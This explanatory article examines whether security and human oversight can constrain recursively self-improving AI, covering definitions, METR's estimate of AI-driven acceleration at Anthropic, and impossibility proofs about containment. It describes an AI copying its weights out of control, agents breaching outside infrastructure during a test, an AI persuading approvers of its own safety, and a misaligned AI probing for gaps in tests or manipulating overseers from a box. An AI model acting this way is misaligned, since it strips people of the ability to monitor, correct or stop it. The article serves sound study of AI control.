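# Can security and oversight constrain recursively self-improving AI?

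## What are recursive self-improvement, security and oversight?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. AI models already speed up the research that produces the next models, and several AI companies expect the process to go much further. Some researchers argue that security and human oversight are futile against systems that keep improving themselves. Others argue that both are necessary, though not enough, and that companies and governments should strengthen them first and test later whether they suffice.

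The disagreement is hard to follow unless its terms are defined. In October 2026, a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement (RSI) would make sense. One member, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the group soon had to stop and clarify what it meant by RSI.

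### Good's argument

The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs in five steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
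4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth, which Good simply introduced with "unquestionably", needs a further premise. Suppose the first machine-designed machine gains ten points on some scale of ability, and each later one gains half as much as the one before. The machines keep getting better, but the total gain never passes twenty points. If each gain is larger than the last, the total grows without limit. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a premise for this step, which he called the proportionality thesis. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions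 from 1965 onwards, quotes the thesis as holding that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

The fifth step includes a condition about control, which Good put in a subordinate clause. The dispute over security and oversight is about whether anyone can meet that condition.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a practical route to an intelligence explosion. Engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" progress Good meant progress far faster than any before in science, and he guessed it would come in 1978. He allowed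 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he bet against it. He wanted the world to end up with a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict.

### Three degrees of the loop

People now use "recursive self-improvement" for much more modest things than Good's machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers systems that revise their own outputs, systems that train on data they generate and systems that conduct AI research. For a discussion of safeguards, these systems are best divided by how much of the work people still do.

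At the lowest degree, human researchers choose the problem and the method, and use AI for parts of the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides that work roughly into engineering and science. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and assemble datasets, while research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time. The workshop found AI most useful for engineering. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this sort of loop "weak recursion" and describes it as old and common in technology. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways.

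At the middle degree of recursive self-improvement, AI does most of the work under human supervision. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a future in which AI development is largely automated but people still set research directions and judge results. Each person then directs far more work than before, and human review becomes the slow part.

The highest degree is full RSI, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark says this would mean each version of Claude could build the next one without people. The *Iron Makes Iron* essay calls full RSI "strong recursion" and argues that no technology has ever achieved it. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues wrote in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that,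 as of October 2026, they knew of no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its successors.

The degrees of RSI have no sharp boundaries. Conitzer asks what to call a process in which people only supply more hardware or approve each step, and AI does everything else. This is not full RSI under the strict definition, because people are still involved. But if the approvers no longer understand what they approve, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe, their role is mostly a formality. The degree therefore depends on what people actually decide.

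A more technical definition shows why the word "recursive" matters for safeguards. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, start from ordinary machine learning, which they write as

*h* = 𝒜(*B*, *E*)

Here 𝒜 is the learning system, *E* is its experience, *h* is the behaviour it learns, and *B* is its inductive bias, the preferences it uses to choose among behaviours that fit the experience equally well. In conventional machine learning, people usually fix *B* in advance. In RSI, the system improves *B* by itself and also revises *U*, the procedure by which it updates *B*. *U* can include the tests for whether a change is an improvement and the means of auditing or undoing a change, so a system that revises *U* may alter the checks on its own later revisions. This definition allows human approval to remain part of the process,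 so a loop may be recursive well before it is full RSI.

### The loop can be a whole laboratory

In an older picture of RSI, one program rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of 2007, one of the entries in Cunningham's collection, was a system designed to understand and modify itself. Today, a language model that works on AI research usually helps to train another model instead of editing itself. Conitzer tried a small version of this as an ordinary user. He asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch, and it carried out every step from that single instruction. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that trained it, as one would expect with so little computing power, so the process was not recursive. But it had the same division between builder and product that a company's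 loop would have.

At company scale, the builder is a laboratory rather than a single program. It includes many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools), the people who direct them, the computers that run experiments, and the code and data they all share. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Anthropic calls the end state a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. Good had already noted that the number of machines hardly matters, because it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several" if they communicated closely enough.

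People can intervene in a laboratory's budgets, shared code, training runs and release decisions, which they could hardly do with a program that rewrites itself in isolation. But a laboratory also has many workers with inside access. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

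### What the safeguards do

Security here means measures that keep outsiders from stealing or tampering with a model, and that keep the model within the systems it is authorised to use. Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that most current frameworks for governing AI assume that a human can observe, evaluate and intervene.

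The practical measures sort into six jobs. Two belong to security:

- Keep thieves out. The company limits who can reach its models, code and data, and checks that nobody has altered them.
- Keep models in. The company runs its agents in isolated computing environments ("sandboxes") and restricts the tools, accounts and network connections they can use.

Four belong to oversight:

- Watch their work. People, often with the help of other AI systems, monitor what the agents do and keep records, so that they can trace a change back to its source.
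- Require human approval. An agent may propose a change to the code, a new training run or wider permissions for itself, but a person has to agree before it goes ahead.
- Admit outside evaluators. Assessors who do not answer to the company test its models and audit its practices. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's.
- Stop the process. People can shut a system down, pause its training or return to an earlier version.

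Sources that otherwise differ a good deal support similar measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes limits on autonomy and access, layered authorisation and monitoring among its defences against catastrophe. The *Iron Makes Iron* essay opposes any ban on using AI to improve AI, but still supports embedded evaluators, audits and rigorous cybersecurity. Companies have also used such measures in practice. According to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed related training runs after its agents breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a cybersecurity test.

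Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They hold nearly everything that makes one model more capable than another, and they are stored in ordinary computer files. Copying them takes very little computing power compared with the enormous amount needed to produce them. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model where the developer cannot monitor it or shut it down, and the developer cannot take back the copy. Cybernews reports that researchers fear leaked model files could let anyone run a powerful closed system independently.

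RSI makes such a leak more dangerous. A thief who has the weights of a model that can do AI research can run copies of it as researchers, and with enough hardware could start a second loop with no oversight. The risk is similar if the model itself moves its weights to outside computers, since switching off the original would leave the copy running. However, a stolen copy comes from a single generation, meaning one turn of the loop in which a company trains a new model and then uses it to help build the next. The copy falls behind unless the thief can keep the loop going.

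### Necessary, sufficient and futile

A thing is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it. It is sufficient if it guarantees the result by itself, and insufficient if it does not. It is futile if it makes no worthwhile difference to the result.

A safeguard can be insufficient without being futile, and it can be futile even if it is necessary. Brakes, for example, are necessary for a safe car but insufficient, because a car with excellent brakes may have bald tyres or a drunk driver. They are not futile on an ordinary road, but they would be once the car had gone over a cliff, even though no car is safe without them.

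Members of the FAR.AI working group filled a spreadsheet with conditions for starting RSI, more than one of which they thought would probably have to hold at once. Conitzer reports that the entries ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI, that is, how to make it pursue what is good for people. One entry, which he doubts was a joke, was that the resulting AI must not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

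With AI, sufficiency also depends on the date, because the thing to be controlled keeps changing. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

The first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences, and the second for the combined ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand and can't be used to calculate a number. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have started with a margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. A claim that safeguards are "sufficient" has to name the system and the setting, because safeguards that work for one generation of AI may fail for the next.

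### The two positions

The futility thesis is the claim that security and oversight make no worthwhile difference to the outcome of RSI. The precondition view is the claim that security and oversight are necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome, and that people should strengthen them before testing whether they suffice.

Few authors state either position in exactly these words, but some come close to the futility thesis. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Roman Yampolskiy, a professor of computer science, and a co-author maintain that the problem of controlling AI that can improve its own abilities has no solution. An article in Scientific American draws on Yampolskiy's work to conclude that no effort by safety-minded companies will make human-level AI safe. Read literally, both are claims that safeguards are insufficient, and the futility thesis goes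 further. Daniel O'Connell, co-founder of the AI testing firm EquiStamp, comes closer to it, telling Cybernews that a self-improving AI will "run circles around whatever guardrails you have in place".

On the other side, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI development should move only as quickly as confidence in its safety allows. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he favours both strengthening alignment, monitoring and human oversight while development continues, and coordinating a slowdown when confidence lags behind. Conitzer doesn't fit neatly on either side. He doesn't object to securing computer systems first, but he is "unsatisfied" with that as a condition for starting RSI, because he thinks nobody yet knows how to reason coherently about what RSI would lead to, and he wants that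 clarity beforehand.

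## How much of AI research do AI systems already do, and is progress speeding up?

The advice to strengthen safeguards first and test them later assumes that there is time to do both. That depends on how quickly one model leads to a better one. If AI systems only help developers with routine coding, new models will keep arriving at about the present rate, and safeguard developers can plan around that. But if AI systems do a large and growing part of the research, each model may arrive sooner than the last, and a safeguard designed for one generation may still be unfinished when the next is in use.

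Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes figures on its own automation and in 2026 let an outside group examine its internal data. The findings may not hold for other companies. OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research and says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

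### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic keeps an index of how far it has automated its AI research. By this index, Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so even 100% would not be full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend partly on how well AI models grade AI work.

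Benjamin Todd, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the earlier ones, which seems doubtful because Anthropic probably started with the easy ones.

The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose that AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it in no time at all, while people do the rest at their old pace. The research then takes 1 − *p* of the time it used to take, so the speed-up is

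1 / (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 26%, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to replace people in half of the work to double the speed, and in 90% of it to make research ten times as fast. So if Anthropic's research has sped up by much more than a third, most of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

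METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power used to train models, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

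The main measurement of progress uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* quotes METR as finding about as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

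METR judges overall, drawing also on the interviews and the other data, that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR adds, in a passage of the report that thezvi quotes, that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic uses more compute each year, but it was already doing so before October 2025. The podcast host Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress now runs at 2 times the old rate, it would run at about 1.2 times without AI.

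People remain in charge of this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people, not from AI doing research alone, which fits the arithmetic above. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

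METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It considered algorithms, data, and compute for both training and experiments, and found no clear obstacle. METR acknowledges that this is one of the weaker findings, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How solid is "twice as fast"?

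Anthropic had reached a similar number before METR did. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. The exact value has some practical importance because Anthropic has tied stronger safeguards to the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

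The estimates vary with what goes into them:

| Speed-up | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest unreleased models | Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) |
| 1.9 | METR's main calculation, with those models included | thezvi |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private August document | Brinsa |
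| 1.4 | METR's calculation with models from all developers included | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The spread across METR's alternative choices of analysis | Bot Mutiny |

All of these are above 1, though the lowest is only slightly above. METR suggests two interpretations of the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the higher figure could be the better estimate.

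A speed-up ratio depends on the earlier rate. Say a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index and now gain 19, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the earlier period was unusually slow, and 13 points a year would have been normal, the speed-up over a normal year is only about 1.5 times. METR accepts that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, makes a different adjustment, for a larger training run, and reads the evidence as showing a speed-up of about 1.4. (This is unrelated to METR's 1.4 for all developers.) In the same invented example, if 5 of the 19 points came from one unusually large run, only 14 are left to compare with the earlier 10. Larger runs require money and chips, and a company can't make that kind of jump every year just because its AI has become better at research.

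METR found that the growth of training compute did not accelerate, which is a partial reply. The newer models provide another. If a single large run had caused a jump, progress should have returned to its old slope afterwards. thezvi grants that the public models alone could show one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change. But Anthropic has since trained three unreleased models, between July and October, and thezvi thinks a single jump no longer explains the results once their scores are included, because the scores kept climbing steeply afterwards.

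This reply seems strong against the claim that there was only one jump, but it is weaker against a jump combined with a modest speed-up, because three more models over a few months provide little evidence to distinguish that from a steady doubling. So 1.4 is still a reasonable reading, and it is within METR's own range.

Every number in the table is also limited because the index measures "well-specified" tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Much of research is less clearly specified. A model can find out whether its code passes a test, but there is no comparable test for whether an experiment was worth running. The measured speed-up therefore tells us more about engineering than about science, a distinction used in Toner and colleagues' workshop. METR says its figure may overstate the real improvement for this reason. The figure could also underestimate progress over the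 coming year if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

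METR has been sceptical of such surveys for some time. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of the answers. METR had reason to be careful because, in a trial it ran in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models are far better now, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

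Counts of code avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A note from METR argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, and simple arithmetic shows why the answer is so far below eight. Suppose that half of a researcher's work is coding, and that output depends equally on code and on everything else:

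output = √code × √everything else

If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. If it writes 1.8 times as many, useful code rises only about 4.4 times, and output about 2.1 times. Researchers also need computing time for their experiments, and writing code faster doesn't give them more of it, so the company speeds up by less than its researchers do.

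None of these steps is precise. Much of the new code may be of little use, for instance, because people now write things that were never worth writing by hand. AI may also help with planning and analysis, which would raise the estimate. Still, by this calculation, a large rise in code is compatible with research speed having roughly doubled, or risen somewhat less than that.

### What the redactions leave uncheckable

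Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether important findings depended on the missing information. The full version was about 100 pages long. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version.

Outsiders can see the index scores and argue about the slope, as Ord and others do, but they cannot run the unreleased models. They also cannot follow most of the reasoning behind the 80% that METR attributes to AI, or the analysis of bottlenecks. The missing bottleneck analysis matters a lot because a forecast of further acceleration depends on there being no bottleneck, and METR is least confident about that finding.

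McCandlish defends the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

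His second reason is hard to dismiss for anyone who thinks rapid RSI is dangerous, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone else. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena it. A legislature or regulator could read the full text without handing it to Anthropic's competitors.

Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not end the dispute. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed internally on some points.

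There is some reason to trust METR's judgement in the meantime. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear of rapid progress, but METR had no financial stake in the answer. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration either. Both facts make a wishful reading of ambiguous data less likely, although they can't replace access to the data.

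### Evidence from public models

METR also tests publicly available models, and these tests do not depend on Anthropic's internal records. In a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from results on public models that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Measurement problems were already clear at the start of the year. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. It therefore depends on knowing how long tasks take people, but in its January revision of the measure, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. Even after the revision, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was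 2.3 times the central estimate. The measured trend also depended somewhat on which tasks were in the set.

AI capabilities become harder to measure as the tasks get longer. To time a person on a month-long task, METR would have to pay someone for a month, and a better model might be out by the end of it. Public models also understate what a company can do, since Anthropic's most capable models were still unreleased. Outside evaluators are therefore measuring systems somewhat behind the ones that do the research.

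### Constant or compounding

If a company's rate of progress doubles, the new rate could hold steady or keep rising. If it holds steady, the company makes two years' worth of progress every 12 months. The speed-up compounds if better models do better research and so produce the next ones sooner. In that case, the first two years' worth takes 12 months, the second takes 6 and the third takes 3.

| Progress at the old rate | Constant speed-up: time elapsed | Compounding speed-up: time elapsed |
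|---|---|---|
| 2 years' worth | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 years' worth | 24 months | 18 months |
| 6 years' worth | 36 months | 21 months |
| 8 years' worth | 48 months | 22.5 months |

The total in the compounding column never passes 24 months, no matter how many rows are added. Taken literally, this would mean unlimited progress within two years. That can't happen, because the time needed to run experiments and make chips would eventually slow the process down. But progress might outpace people's ability to check the models within a few rows.

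The two columns are identical in the first row, and METR's measurements cover roughly one year. A straight line twice as steep as before fits both. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether the line is bending upwards, and a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is far too wide to show that.

Which future follows depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each step is two years' worth of progress, the first step takes 12 months, and each step makes AI research twice as fast. If each step needs the same amount of research as the last, it takes half the time, as in the compounding column. If it needs twice as much, the two effects cancel and every step takes 12 months. If it needs three times as much, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

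Economists study this with more careful models. In a note on one such model, METR describes the question as whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In a September 2026 paper, a team led by Tom Cunningham, who also writes for METR, found that the feedback loops are not yet that strong. This is compatible with METR's assessment of Anthropic, because AI can double the speed of research without that doubling leading to another.

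Cunningham's finding describes only the present, and the feedback should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work. By the formula above, going from 20% to 30% of the work adds little speed, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. METR thinks that AI's contribution to the acceleration at Anthropic has been growing, and sees a significant risk of still faster progress because it found no strong diminishing returns. Neither point establishes that the speed-up will compound, but they make it unwise to plan on the assumption that it won't.

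The people who build and check safeguards could adapt once to a constant doubling, for example by hiring more staff or by making companies wait before they use a new model in research. With compounding, they would have to keep adapting. If each row of the table is one generation and a proper check of a new model takes three months, the check takes up a quarter of the first interval, half of the second and all of the third. In the fourth, the next model is ready six weeks before the check on the current one finishes.

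## Why do some researchers think no safeguard can hold a self-improving AI?

If new models arrive faster than people can check them, a company could hold each one back until its check is finished. This helps only if the check can find serious problems and the model stays contained. Some researchers doubt both, for reasons that have little to do with speed. They argue that no test can determine for every program whether it will do harm, that a far more capable system will find a way past any barrier, and that people will eventually stop understanding the systems they are supposed to oversee.

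### The halting problem

The most rigorous of these arguments comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computer programs can compute. Its best-known result is about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

Running the program answers the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have tried for more than 250 years to prove that there is no such number. A general test for halting would settle whether one exists.

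In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no program can solve the halting problem for every program and every input. The core of the proof is short:

1. Suppose that a perfect halting test exists.
2. Write a contrary program that applies the test to itself and then does the opposite. It runs forever if the test's answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs forever".
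3. Either answer is wrong, so the test isn't perfect after all.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended this result to AI in a paper that a journal published in 2021. They grant that engineers might write down a perfectly reliable set of rules against harming people, and ask whether anyone could then guarantee containment. By containment they mean a control program that blocks the AI whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. The control program therefore needs a harm test, which takes any program *R* with any input *D* and determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running *R* on *D* will harm people. They prove that there is no such test:

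1. Suppose that a perfect harm test exists.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* only computes, with no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody.
3. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I*. If *T* stops, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
4. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* stops, and only then.
5. So applying the harm test to HaltHarm reveals whether *T* stops. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, the harm test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

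For example, if *T* is the program that searches the even numbers, the harm test would have to settle a centuries-old mathematical question to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

To apply the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. A perfect control program would then have to judge cases like HaltHarm correctly too. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the problem well beyond harm. It shows that if some programs have a particular property of what programs compute and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

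Self-improvement adds the question of whether a safe system stays safe when it changes itself. In a single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats an upgrade as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He uses Rice's theorem to show that, for a broad class of upgrade rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the upgrade preserves its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

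This conclusion is too broad. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program counts as "safe" if it produces an answer for every input, and the upgrade keeps its answer to one input and removes the rest. Anyone who knows the current version is safe therefore knows, without testing, that the next one won't be. With other upgrade rules the question is undecidable, so no single test covers them all. But a company doesn't have to permit every kind of upgrade. Gumbau Mezquita notes that restricting the system to a small, fixed set of changes can avoid the theorem, though it also limits self-improvement.

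Haider explains in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that an AI designing other AIs faces a similar limit. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and it is trying to build a more powerful successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to trust the successor's proofs. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove its own soundness, let alone that of a stronger system. So having an AI do the design work doesn't remove the problem of verification.

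Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt go beyond these theorems. They argue that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions, and that people could do none of these reliably. For instance, people would have to be about as intelligent as the superintelligence to predict exactly what it will do. Partial confidence might still be possible, but Yampolskiy and Hunt consider this unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

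The last step matters a great deal because no technology is guaranteed not to fail. If a failure could end humanity, even a small chance of one may be too much, and that is a serious reason not to build the system. If someone builds it anyway, it should still have safeguards.

### A test that errs on the side of caution

A cautious test only has to be right when it labels a program "safe", whereas a perfect test has to be right about every program. The cautious test approves what it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including safe programs for which it finds no proof.

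| The program | Perfect test | Cautious test |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, and the test finds a proof | Approves | Approves |
| Safe, but the test finds no proof | Approves | Rejects |
| Harmful | Rejects | Rejects |

The halting problem rules out the middle column but not the last one. A cautious test can reject HaltHarm without determining whether *T* stops. It could also require every program to have a built-in limit of, say, a million steps. All such programs stop, so testers can run them in isolation and see what they do.

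The middle row shows the drawback of a cautious test. A test that rejects every system is perfectly cautious but useless, so the practical question is how many useful systems a cautious test would let through.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) are optimistic about this. They accept the impossibility result but stress that it applies to arbitrary programs, while engineers can choose which programs to build. If engineers start with components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build infinitely many systems with that property.

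They also describe a simpler method for any model that always finishes its computation. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects. The combined system runs more slowly, and the default answers may make it less accurate.

The guarantee depends on how well the judge recognises harm, and Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. No one can yet write a program that recognises everything that would harm people. Agents raise another problem because they call a model repeatedly in a loop. Each output might pass the judge while the whole sequence does damage or never ends. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, proposes forcing the agent to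 finish in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which human specialists can examine. It is hard to see how an agent that conducts AI research could work under such a limit.

Checking every possible input isn't practical either, even though the number is finite for inputs of a fixed length. A 40-character message, at 8 bits per character, has 2<sup>320</sup> possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

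Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose having AI find the proofs. A proof may be very hard to find, but a simple program can check it. They mention a checker for one large library of mathematics that takes only 300 lines of code. The AI would be allowed to write a program and a proof that the program meets human specifications, but not the program that checks the proof. Special hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. The AI wouldn't need to be trustworthy, because even a superintelligence cannot prove a falsehood.

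This would take a lot of work. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs that pass will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy to verify. Today's leading models are neural networks, so developers would have to translate what these models have learned into ordinary code. They would also need a formal specification of what the code must not do. No one has such a specification for "don't drive humanity extinct", but a requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is much easier to formalise. Proof is therefore closer to practical use for some security measures than for the safety of an AI's behaviour as a whole.

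Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this sort of reply. They note that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while people would want a superintelligence to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a good argument that the cautious test would greatly limit what a superintelligence could be used for, but it doesn't show that the test is impossible.

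They illustrated how hard containment would be with the "busy beaver", a very simple abstract computer that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine its size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general. In 2016, nobody was sure which machine held the record at size five, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. People can therefore sometimes solve particular cases of a problem that no algorithm can solve in general, though this one took decades and concerned machines vastly simpler than any AI model.

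Most of the safeguards that companies use don't depend on a perfect test for harm. A sandbox with no network connection, for example, blocks all messages, whether or not they are harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones without worrying about it. The researchers doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. One reason is that a misaligned AI might search for the cases that a test misses, which ordinary apps don't do.

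### The capability gap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), divides methods for controlling such an AI into two groups. Motivation selection shapes what the AI aims at, so it overlaps with what other authors call alignment. Capability control limits what the AI can do, whatever it aims at. It includes four methods:

- **Boxing** confines the AI physically or restricts its communication. A sealed box is safer, but people get little benefit from what is inside it, and any channel out can be used to manipulate them.
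- **Incentives** make the AI depend on rewards that people control. They fail if the AI does not expect people to pay, or finds another way to get what it wants.
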